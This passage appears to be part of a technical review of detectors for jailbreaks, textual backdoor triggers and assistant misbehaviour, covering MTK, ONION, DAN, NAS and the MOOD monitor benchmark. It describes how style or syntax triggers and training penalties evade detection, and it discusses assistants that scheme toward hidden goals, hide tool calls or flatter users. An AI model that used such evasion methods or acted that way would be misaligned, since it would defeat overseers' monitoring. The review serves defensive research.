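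Jain and colleagues had used the same kind of optimiser and found it hard to lower perplexity without spoiling the attack. Lowering HiddenDetect's score was much easier. Activation-based detectors can respond to fluent attacks that perplexity misses, but these results suggest that at least some of them are easier to evade deliberately than perplexity is.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose a detector called Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which follows a prompt through all the layers of a model. It keeps a reference set of harmless prompts and plainly harmful requests. At each layer, it finds the $k$ harmless references nearest to the prompt and checks how many harmful references are nearer still. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, explain how these counts become one number per layer. If $m_j$ harmful references are nearer than the $j$-th harmless one, that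 harmless reference has rank $j+m_j$ among all the references, and MTK takes the average of the $k$ ranks:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(j+m_j)$$ Suppose $k$ is 3 and the nearest references, in order, are harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless. The harmless ones hold ranks 1, 3 and 6, so the average is 3.33. If all three came first, it would be 2. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of these averages.

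MTK is based on the idea that a jailbreak starts out among harmful requests and moves towards harmless ones in later layers. With Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about preventing theft. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% of attacks tailored to evade it. The same team designed the detector and these attacks, so an outside attacker might find a better attack.

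### Prompts from real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, three other activation- or gradient-based detectors and a windowed perplexity filter on twelve families of published attacks. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At these thresholds, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, depending on the model, and windowed perplexity flagged 12.2% to 17.4%. Real prompts differ from curated ones in style and subject, and this background shift alone more than doubled the false alarm rate.

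Setting the threshold on real users' prompts corrected most of the error but lowered the detection rate. The table gives the results for Llama 3. The last column covers one family that uses machine-optimised text, and the other columns are averages over the twelve families. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of unsafe examples, where gradients describe how training would change the model's parameters. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of harmless and harmful prompts.

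| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | One machine-optimised family, caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 94.7% | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 93.8% | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 59.1% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 59.5% | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |

Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the table is not a ranking, because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for the comparison. The last column is more informative than the order of the rows. Windowed perplexity caught every prompt in a family that the other four detectors missed completely, although it did little better than guessing overall. The others caught more of the fluent attacks, so a perplexity filter can complement them even though it is weak by itself.

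AUROC can be misleading for translated attacks. On harmful requests in a less widely used language, MTK with Llama 2 had an AUROC of 90.2%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 3.4% of these prompts, whereas a detector with that AUROC would catch about 57% if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. With Llama 3, MTK caught 75.2% of the same family. The attacks' scores can cluster just below the threshold, which hardly affects AUROC but makes the detector miss most of them. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, some of them probably from harmless conversations in the same language.

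Detection also depended on the reference set. When the team redrew only the references, MTK with Mistral caught anywhere from none to all of one attack family. With Llama 3, adding references that resembled this family raised detection of it from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

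### How many flags are attacks

Attacks are probably a small share of the prompts that most chatbots receive, so even a modest false alarm rate can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. Suppose a service uses the windowed filter from the 2023 trial and receives one million harmless prompts and 100 attacks. At a false alarm rate of 8.9%, the filter flags 89,000 harmless prompts. Even if it catches all 100 attacks, only about 0.1% of the flagged prompts are attacks.

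The table repeats the calculation with other error rates. The second and third rows use the average detection rates of MTK and the linear probe with Llama 3, and the last row describes a hypothetical detector.

| False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | 100 | 89,000 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 74 | 50,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 42 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
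| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 10,000 attacks instead of 100, about 10% of the flags in the first row would be correct. Even a correct flag may prevent little harm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of giving actionable help.

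An operator could send flagged prompts to a second check instead of blocking them, as Jain and colleagues suggested. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of the 89,000 harmless prompts and catches all 100 attacks, 890 false alarms remain and about 10% of the final flags are correct. This assumes that the guard model is no more error-prone on unusual prompts than on ordinary ones, which is doubtful. The second check also can't catch fluent attacks that the first filter never flags.

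Counting flags by user is more promising for attacks that need many attempts. Someone who submits 20 machine-optimised prompts would collect close to 20 flags, while an ordinary user who sends 20 prompts would collect 1.8 on average. But false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. A person who often pastes code, or who writes in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data, could collect as many flags as the attacker.

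## Trials of detectors against backdoor triggers in wording and style

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of a classifier's training examples and gives all of those examples the same label. The trained classifier handles ordinary inputs normally but gives the attacker's label to almost any input that contains the trigger. For example, a sentiment classifier might label every review that includes "I watched this 3D movie" as positive, however harsh the rest of the review is.

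In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe backdoor attacks as exploiting task-irrelevant features, which Arora and colleagues would call background features. The trigger can be a word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a writing style. Researchers measure an attack by its success rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes to which the model assigns the attacker's label. Without a defence, the rate is often close to 100%.

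Poisoning also makes the trigger, which is equally rare under every label in clean data, predict one label almost perfectly. The classifier therefore learns to give it a large weight, much as the bird classifiers did with habitat. A confidence detector should be of little use, because the classifier assigns high confidence to the attacker's label. A density detector can still flag triggered text if its reference data are clean and the trigger makes the text less probable. Detection is also more clearly worthwhile here than for book reviews, since nearly every triggered input gets a wrong answer.

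### Deleting one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a defence that uses perplexity to find the trigger inside a text. GPT-2 first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text. ONION then deletes each word in turn, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains, and gives the deleted word a suspicion score:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION removes every word whose deletion lowers the text's perplexity by more than a threshold, then passes the rest of the text to the classifier. In the review "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", deleting the trigger "mn" lowers the perplexity by 148.78. A developer can choose the lowest threshold that preserves accuracy on clean validation data, or set it to zero if no such data is available.

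Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks that insert words or sentences, on film reviews, offensive tweets and news stories. ONION lowered attack success by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. In the rare-word attack on a BERT classifier of film reviews, ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 reviews, and the attack still succeeded on 18% of those. Some of these successes are probably ordinary errors, since the classifier also mistakes some untouched negative reviews for positive ones. The attack succeeded on all of the other 222 reviews, where ONION left the trigger in place.

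ONION often removes words that aren't triggers. Only 56% of the words it deleted from triggered reviews were triggers. In one clean review, "soccer" scored 86.90, slightly more than the trigger "mb" scored in another review. Qi and colleagues' breakdown gives an accuracy of 90.3% for clean reviews that lost no words and 83.3% for those that lost one, although they saw no link between accuracy and the number of words lost. Reviews with unusual words may simply be harder to classify. The size of the difference is uncertain because the breakdown averages to 87.8%, while the table gives an overall accuracy of 89.95%.

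ONION can find trigger words even when they are common. It reduced attack success on the same classifier by 54.7 points when the triggers were common words, compared with 59.7 points for rare ones. The attack inserts words at random positions, where even a common word is usually improbable.

ONION should be weaker on longer texts because one word has less effect on the average surprisal. Suppose ordinary words have a surprisal of 4 nats and the trigger has 12. Deleting a trigger that was added to a 19-word review lowers the perplexity by about 27, but for a 230-word review the drop is only about 2. The evidence on long reviews is mixed. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend a classifier of IMDB reviews. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) set a separate threshold for each dataset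 and found that ONION missed only 12.8% of IMDB reviews with a rare-word trigger.

Triggers of several words are hard to detect by deleting one word at a time, because the other words stay in place and perplexity hardly changes. In the same tests by Chen and colleagues, ONION missed every short film review that contained a trigger sentence.

### Triggers in sentence structure and style

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger. They rewrote training sentences to open with a subordinate clause, so that "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The table gives their results for BERT on short film reviews.

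| Trigger | Average perplexity of the text | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224.4 | | |
| Rare word | 302.3 | 100% | 40.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 249.2 | 100% | 81.3% |
| Sentence structure | 186.7 | 98.2% | 98.0% |

ONION works when the trigger is a token that is improbable in its position. In the rewritten sentence, every word fits its context, and deleting "you" would make the text less fluent, so ONION has no trigger word to find. Filtering by the perplexity of the whole text would do no better, since the rewritten reviews have lower perplexity than ordinary ones. This is partly because the team discarded paraphrases to which GPT-2, the model ONION also uses, gave very high perplexity.

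Style triggers gave similar results. *Mind the Style of Text!* describes an attack that uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite reviews in the style of the Bible. ONION lowered the attack's success rate on BERT only from 94.7% to 94.6%. Across three datasets and three classifiers, ONION reduced the success rate of style triggers by an average of 0.83 percentage points, compared with 66.92 for inserted words and 45.49 for inserted sentences.

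Some of the style attack's success may not come from the backdoor, because a change of style can mislead a classifier that nobody has poisoned. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) applied a corrected measure of success to one of the three datasets, hate speech, and obtained about 1%. A change of style can also change the meaning. When Qi and colleagues used style alone to fool clean classifiers of film reviews, annotators judged that only 49.5% of the successful rewrites kept the original sentiment. That sample overstates the problem for backdoors, because it contains only rewrites that changed the classifier's answer, but it shows that style rewrites are not always pure background shifts.

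Although perplexity misses these triggers, the attack works best when the classifier can easily recognise them. In *Hidden Killer*, a syntactic structure found in 32% of the training sentences gave a success rate of 88.9%, while one found in 0.01% gave 96.9%. Among styles, BERT could learn to tell Bible-style rewrites from originals with 94.7% accuracy, and the attack using that style succeeded 94.7% of the time. For tweet-style rewrites, the figures were 78.4% and 72.3%. An attacker therefore has a reason to choose a distinctive background, which a detector sensitive to that background could pick up.

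A defender can also try to standardise the background instead of detecting triggers. Rewriting every input into a common sentence structure cut the success rate of the structure trigger on BERT from 98.2% to 62.0%, but also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 90.9% to 79.3%. Translating inputs into Chinese and back only cut the trigger's success rate to 91.6%.

### Distance in the poisoned model's activations

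A poisoned classifier must encode the trigger to act on it. DAN, a detector built by Chen and colleagues, is designed to detect this encoding in the activations. At every layer, it computes an input's Mahalanobis distance from a small set of clean examples. It then standardizes each layer's distance using the mean and standard deviation for held-out clean examples, and takes the largest result as the score.

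DAN needs every layer because different attacks are detectable in different layers. For one rare-word attack on BERT, distances in the sixth layer separated triggered from clean reviews with an AUROC of 99.2%, but distances in the twelfth layer, the last, reached only 51.8%. Taking the maximum across layers preserves a signal confined to one layer. If an input is 8 standard deviations from the mean in one layer and at the mean in the other eleven, the maximum is 8, but the average is only 0.67. In an ablation over four attacks, the maximum missed 0.8% of triggered reviews, the average 8.3%, and the last layer alone 69.6%.

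With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean validation inputs, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of triggered inputs on short film reviews, 3.1% on IMDB and 9.5% on tweets. ONION missed 39.5%, 25.1% and 67.7%, respectively. But with DeBERTa, a newer network than BERT, DAN missed 44.9% of the reviews that contained a trigger sentence.

All of these triggers were inserted words or sentences. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also tested DAN and its own detector, Neuron Activation State (NAS), on structure and style triggers. NAS computes the share of neurons whose activation lies within three standard deviations of its mean on clean inputs. BERT has 9,216 output neurons (12 layers of 768). If each neuron's activation followed a Gaussian, about 28 would fall outside that range for an ordinary input. A trigger that pushed another 200 outside would lower the share inside from 99.7% to 97.5%.

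The table shows AUROCs averaged over four datasets. RAP is an earlier defence that adds a chosen word to the input and measures how much the classifier's output changes.

| Trigger | RAP | DAN | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 66.1% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| Inserted sentence | 74.6% | 76.7% | 97.8% |
| Style | 51.5% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
| Sentence structure | 55.8% | 89.0% | 91.8% |

Both activation detectors respond to the style and structure triggers that ONION could not remove. DAN did slightly better on them than on inserted words. The two papers report conflicting results for DAN. On short film reviews with a trigger sentence, it missed only 0.3% of attacks in its designers' tests but had an AUROC of 64.6% in the tests by Yi and colleagues. Different trigger sentences and training may explain some of the gap. Each team was testing its own method against rivals, so an independent comparison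 would be more convincing than either result.

Yi and colleagues use NAS to decide which inputs to repair. They accept a false alarm rate of up to about 20%, then bring the unusual activations of flagged inputs back into the clean range before classifying them. A false alarm does less harm this way than if every flagged input were refused.

An attacker who controls training can try to make triggered inputs harder to detect. Chen and colleagues tested this against their own detector, DAN, by training poisoned classifiers with a penalty on the distance between triggered and clean activations at every layer. The share of sentence triggers that DAN missed rose from 0.3% to 10.2%, while the share for rare-word triggers rose only from 0% to 1.5%. The penalty reduced the distances overall, but triggered inputs could still be detected at some layers. A specialised attacker might find a better attack.

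### When the reference data contain the trigger

DAN and NAS require the defender to have some clean data. Chen and colleagues consider this requirement easy to meet, and it often is for a user who downloads a poisoned model and tests it on their own examples. The requirement is much harder to meet for someone who trains on a poisoned third-party dataset, because examples held out from that dataset may also contain the trigger.

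A density detector fitted to poisoned data learns to treat the trigger as normal. Suppose 10% of the training reviews are 20 words long with "cf" inserted at a random position, and the rest are ordinary reviews of about the same length. A language model that learns this pattern gives "cf" a probability of about 1 in 200 at each position, a surprisal of 5.3 nats. If a model fitted to clean text gave it 12 nats, training on the poisoned reviews would remove more than half of that surprisal. ONION avoids this problem if it uses a GPT-2 model not trained on the poisoned dataset. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the task data, as Arora and colleagues did for their perplexity detector, would introduce the problem.

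Triggered examples in the reference data distort an activation detector's fit and raise its threshold. The table gives results for an invented example in which a single activation has variance 1 and a mean of 0 for clean inputs and 6 for triggered ones. Contamination pulls the fitted mean towards 6 and widens the fitted spread. If the threshold flags 5% of a reference set in which 10% of examples contain the trigger, it catches at most half of the triggered examples, even when they have the highest scores.

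| Triggered share of the reference data | Distance of a typical triggered input, in fitted standard deviations | Most triggered inputs that a 5% threshold can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 100% |
| 1% | 5.1 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 50% |
| 33% | 1.3 | 15% |

The last row is realistic for some published attacks. *Hidden Killer* poisoned 20% of the training data in one BERT setting. If the data have two equally common classes and the attacker adds the trigger to a random 20% of examples and labels them all positive, a third of the positive class contains the trigger.

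Checking the data by hand is unreliable for fluent triggers. Annotators in that study tried to pick out machine-altered reviews from a mix of normal and triggered ones. For the triggered reviews, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.5% when the trigger was an inserted word and 9.9% with the structure trigger.

Some defences look for poisoned examples in the training data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes activation clustering, which runs the whole training set through the model trained on it, compresses the last hidden layer's activations and divides them into two groups. The defender then examines both groups to decide which is poisoned. The method needs no clean reference set, and a large share of poisoned examples should make the poisoned group easier to find. BKI, another method of this type, searches the training data for words that are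 frequent and influential. It reduced attack success on short film reviews by 16.1 points on average, while ONION reduced it by 44.4 points in the same comparison.

### Large language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers with fewer than 200 million parameters. Researchers now plant the same triggers in large generative models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, uses Bible and Shakespeare styles and the subordinate-clause structure from *Hidden Killer*.

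ONION is also weak against style triggers in large language models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it against several attacks. On news stories, an attack called CBA succeeded 26% to 50% of the time despite ONION, depending on the model, while Paraesthesia, whose trigger is an emotional style of writing, succeeded at least 98% of the time. On a second dataset, Paraesthesia's success rate was 100% with every model. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports a similar result for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. GPT-2's perplexity scores detected the inserted word "cf" but not triggers that read naturally.

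*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses input length as the trigger, for instance a length of 90 or more, so the text need not be unusual. ONION gave limited protection because no word activated the backdoor. Unlike the rare sentence structures that worked best against BERT, a triggering length also occurs in many harmless inputs, and a detector that scores only the input would have to flag those inputs too.

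A defender can also test the model instead of each input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that puts examples in the prompt, some of which contain a second trigger. A backdoored model readily adopts that trigger even when only a small minority of the examples contain it, whereas a clean model follows the majority. This could reveal a backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the original trigger, but it would not show which users' inputs contain the original trigger.

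The results for activation distance are harder to extend to large language models. DAN measures distance from the mean of each class, and a model that writes free text has no fixed classes. Its clean reference data would have to cover everything that people legitimately ask about, including poetry and scripture, or the detector would flag harmless requests in those styles. DAN also needs the model's activations, which people who use a model through a commercial interface usually cannot see, so only the provider could run a detector like it. *ConfGuard* (2025) points out a similar limit in several existing defences, which need the model's full output scores that end users cannot see.

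## Out-of-distribution detectors added to a safety monitor

A company that runs its own chatbot can read the model's activations and train a guard model, so it can combine the guard with an OOD detector. Feng and colleagues tested this combination in May 2026 with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). The jailbreak trials scored prompts, whereas MOOD scores whole conversations. In most of its test sets, the user does nothing wrong and the assistant misbehaves.

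### Seven kinds of misbehaviour left out of training

Developers train guard models on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to an existing guard. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted dataset, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that the dataset leaves out, such as insecure code and extreme flattery.

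To check for leakage, they gave a language model a description of what makes each test set unusual and had it search samples of the data for matches. At least 92.8% of each test set matched its description, compared with at most 7.8% of the guard's training data. The team attributes most of the training-data matches to the language model's mistakes. The highest training-data rate, 7.8%, was for "controlling" behaviour, in which the assistant steers users into harming their own interests. The guard also catches this failure better than the other new ones, so it may be less new than they are. Conversation length and reading level overlap heavily between the training and test sets, so neither would distinguish the test sets.

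Some of the labels are doubtful. The flattery set includes a plain reply about where to find a recipe for parmesan puffs, and the jailbreak set includes sensible advice on disputing a card payment. Flagging either one would count as a correct detection.

### Adding the guard's score to the detector's

For the perplexity detector, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations and averaged over the tokens of both user and assistant. For the Mahalanobis detector, they fitted one Gaussian to the guard's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe conversation. They then added the detector's score to the guard's:

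$$S_{\mathrm{combined}}(x)=S_{\mathrm{guard}}(x)+\lambda S_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)$$

The combined score $S_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is the average of the two detectors' normalised scores. The threshold is the score that only 1% of safe in-distribution conversations exceed.

Adding the guard and detector scores only approximates flagging whatever either one would flag alone. Two moderate scores can together exceed the threshold, and a low guard score can offset a high detector score. In the invented example below, the guard score is negative for conversations that seem safe, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the monitor flags totals above 28.

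| Conversation | Guard score | Mahalanobis distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe conversation | −5 | 60 | 25 |
| Familiar kind of harm | +4 | 61 | 34.5 |
| Encoded jailbreak | −2 | 68 | 32 |
| Harmless joke in Swahili | −6 | 72 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0, the guard alone would catch only the familiar harm. The combined monitor also catches the jailbreak, but it flags the joke too, even though the guard rates the joke as the safest of the four.

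Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. This keeps the test fair, because no OOD data influence the weight, but it also means that nothing in the procedure limits false alarms on harmless unfamiliar conversations. A larger $\lambda$ increases both these false alarms and detections.

### Gains on jailbreaks, almost none on tool use

The table gives recall at the 1% threshold for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

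| What the assistant does | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm (ID) | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Answers a disguised harmful request (jailbreak) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Misuses tools or invents their results (missing tools) | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Makes tool calls it doesn't disclose | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
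| Writes insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Plans to pursue a hidden goal (scheming) | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Flatters the user extremely | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Steers the user into self-damaging behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

These averages include the familiar harms in the top row. On just the seven new kinds, recall is 31.3% for the guard alone and 39.2% with both detectors. Recall rises most on jailbreaks, by almost 24 percentage points. Jailbreaks are also the set where the disguise is most clearly a background feature, since a request may be encoded or set in a fictional scene. MOOD has no harmless requests in the same disguises, so it can't show how many of those the monitor would flag.

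With this model, every method catches less than 3% of the missing-tools conversations. Flagging 1% of conversations at random would catch 1% of them, and the guard with both detectors does no better than chance on missing tools or insecure code.

The detectors' value also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. If the guard alone may flag 2% of safe ID conversations instead of 1%, its average recall rises to 44.1%, and this increase is most of what the detectors add at 1%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises recall further, to 56.3%. At 0.5%, no detector adds more than 2.3 points. These comparisons are rough because the appendix they come from reports slightly lower figures at 1% for the two Mahalanobis combinations than the main results do.

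Feng and colleagues also combined five guards, flagging a conversation if the highest of the five scores passed a threshold. They hoped the scores would differ on unfamiliar inputs, but the scores were highly correlated and average recall fell to 37.1%.

### What the tokens and activations show

The two detectors miss the tool-use failures for different reasons. In one example, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Because the call is correctly formatted, only a few of its tokens have high perplexity under a language model, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes them. But flattery runs through a whole reply, so many tokens have high perplexity.

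To study the Mahalanobis detector, the team projected the activations of the largest guard, Qwen2.5 32B, onto the directions in which they vary most. The in-distribution conversations lie mainly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattery and controlling behaviour fall along the same line, so the detector does not score them as very unusual. Tool misuse and insecure code lie well away from it, and the team reports that the detector improves recall most on sets like these.

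That last finding holds only for relative improvement. For this guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain but a small absolute one, while jailbreak recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. Evidently, conversations can lie far from the line in a two-dimensional plot without many of them crossing a threshold computed from thousands of activations. Feng and colleagues add that a guard may discard distinctions that its training did not require, which is similar to Li and colleagues' objection to detectors built on classifiers.

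The guard's activations still worked better than those of the original pretrained model, with an average recall of 44.8% against 39.4%. Chen and colleagues had found that pretrained activations were much better for detecting a new background and fine-tuned ones were better for detecting new classes. MOOD's unsafe sets mix both kinds of shift, so the results are compatible. The paper does not compare how often the two cause false alarms on harmless unfamiliar text, which would be useful to know.

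Other work on anomaly detection from activations has had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors on models with deliberately odd behaviour and found that they distinguished anomalous from normal behaviour well on some tasks. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called its results discouraging because a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that the detectors did not reliably catch. A normalising flow, which is a more flexible density model, only matched Mahalanobis distance. These experiments use different models and failures from MOOD, so they do not replicate it. No independent team appears to have published a replication by October 2026.

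### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six base models. The table gives average recall, including familiar harms.

| Base model | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
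| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen model with both detectors slightly outperforms a guard with about 20 times as many parameters. The Gemma results are weaker, with the 2B monitor and both detectors doing worse than the 9B guard alone. The benefit of using both detectors nearly vanishes at 27B. The team suspects poor training settings, because it used the same ones at every size. The detectors helped on all six models, but the prediction that much larger production models would do even better rests mainly on three Qwen models.

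A developer could instead train the guard on more kinds of failure. To test this, the team trained guards on the original data plus one of the seven test sets and measured recall on the other six. Adding the hidden tool calls raised Gemma 2 9B's recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, which is unsurprising because the two sets are similar.

Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the six other sets to separate such similarity from a real benefit of variety. In the "union", six guards are each trained on one additional set, and a conversation counts as caught if any of them flags it. In the "all-but-one" version, a single guard is trained on all six. For Gemma 2 9B, the single guard caught much more scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and many more hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). Insecure code remained nearly undetectable, at 1.9%.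 They conclude that varied data help with some new failures, but not reliably.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six guards has its own 1% false alarm rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of safe ID conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. The single guard's average recall over the seven held-out sets was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Varied training data may therefore help more than the detectors when a developer can collect examples of related failures. The detectors remain useful for failures nobody has thought of yet, and a developer could use both.

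### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations are the benchmark's closest example of a pure background shift. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, again at the 1% threshold.

| Monitor | Average recall on harm | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
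| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

These rates are for the combined scores, so they don't show that perplexity itself reacts less to Swahili than Mahalanobis distance does. Perplexity may have received a smaller weight, and the guard's low scores for these conversations may also have cancelled more of perplexity's effect.

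The "stated uncertainty" row uses a model prompted to estimate how certain it is whether a conversation is acceptable. It added 2.4 points of recall with hardly any false alarms on Swahili. But with four of the six base models, the uncertainty score alone caught less than 1% of harmful conversations, so it is not a dependable substitute.

The guard's 0.0% is ambiguous, because a guard would flag none of these conversations if it understood Swahili or if it could not recognise harm in Swahili at all. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it cannot distinguish these cases. A guard can give the same verdicts across languages without understanding the requests. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translated users' requests to AI agents into five languages and found that the verdicts of one guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, never changed. Its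 verdicts were also the same when they withheld the request.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a novelty detector trained only on safe English text performs consistently in more than 14 languages. The detector uses three text-embedding models to compare each prompt's nearest neighbours with those of about 40,000 safe prompts, and flags prompts whose neighbourhoods are unusual. By the paper's stated procedure, however, the harmful test examples come from each benchmark and the safe ones from the paper's own corpus. If that corpus is English, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would also score very well. A convincing test needs safe and harmful prompts in the same language.

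### Who gets the false alarms

A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate guarantees that rate only for conversations like those used to set it. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations, of which 1,000 are in Swahili. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flags 9,990 of the others and 984 of the Swahili ones. The overall false alarm rate is 1.1%, too close to the 1% target to raise concern, even though almost every Swahili conversation triggers a false alarm.

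How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. A silent second check would barely affect the user, but refusals or account suspensions could shut out speakers of a language. Speakers of such languages often get worse service already. In *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests for African languages, models gave more off-target or incoherent answers in the African languages than in English. They also refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, but with no clear difference between English and the African languages. A monitor that blocked prompts because of their language would add a gap in refusals that the models don't clearly have now.

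Guard models can also treat languages unequally even without an OOD detector. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the language of the request and kept every tool call and label identical. One 30-billion-parameter guard blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the safe steps when requests were in Amharic. Swahili changed about as many verdicts as Turkish, but in no consistent direction. The changes were also concentrated in a few requests. When one instruction was translated into Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps taken to carry it out, compared with 12% in English. An average over a whole language can therefore hide a user whom the guard blocks almost completely.

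### Adding harmless novelty to the training data

Feng and colleagues tested their proposed fix for such false alarms on Swahili. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

An invented example shows how so few conversations can have such a large effect. Suppose the Gaussian is fitted to 3,600 activations from each of 10,000 training conversations, so a typical squared distance is 3,600 and a typical distance is 60. Swahili moves the activations by 40 standard deviations along one direction. With no Swahili in the training data, this shift adds 1,600 to the squared distance and raises the distance to about 72. If twenty of the training conversations (0.2%) are in Swahili, they lie so far out that they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 4.2. The shift then adds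 only about 380 to the squared distance, and the distance falls to about 63. With a weight of 0.5, the joke from the earlier example now scores 25.5 instead of 30, so it passes.

The remedy therefore takes little effort, and the alarms supply candidates for the 20 examples. It still needs a reviewer who reads the language, and somebody has to notice that the alarms share a harmless cause. That is easier for Swahili, which has many speakers, than for a small language, a dialect or one person's unusual way of writing, so the groups with the fewest users would probably wait longest for the remedy.

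The remaining 7.6% is more than seven times the rate for familiar conversations, and the rate in practice may be higher. The test covers one language and one base model, and its text is machine-translated. One sample is a knock-knock joke translated word for word, which loses the English pun on "orange". People who write Swahili themselves may mix in English or slang, which 20 translated examples might not cover.

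Letting the detector update itself on live traffic would avoid the work of review, but it is risky. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studied detectors that add the most unusual recent inputs to a list of OOD examples without checking them. When a batch contains only ordinary inputs, these detectors add the slightly odd ones to the list. When real outliers were few and arrived in bursts, such detectors scored 16.3 percentage points lower in AUROC than versions that never updated.

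### Attacks from the accepted region

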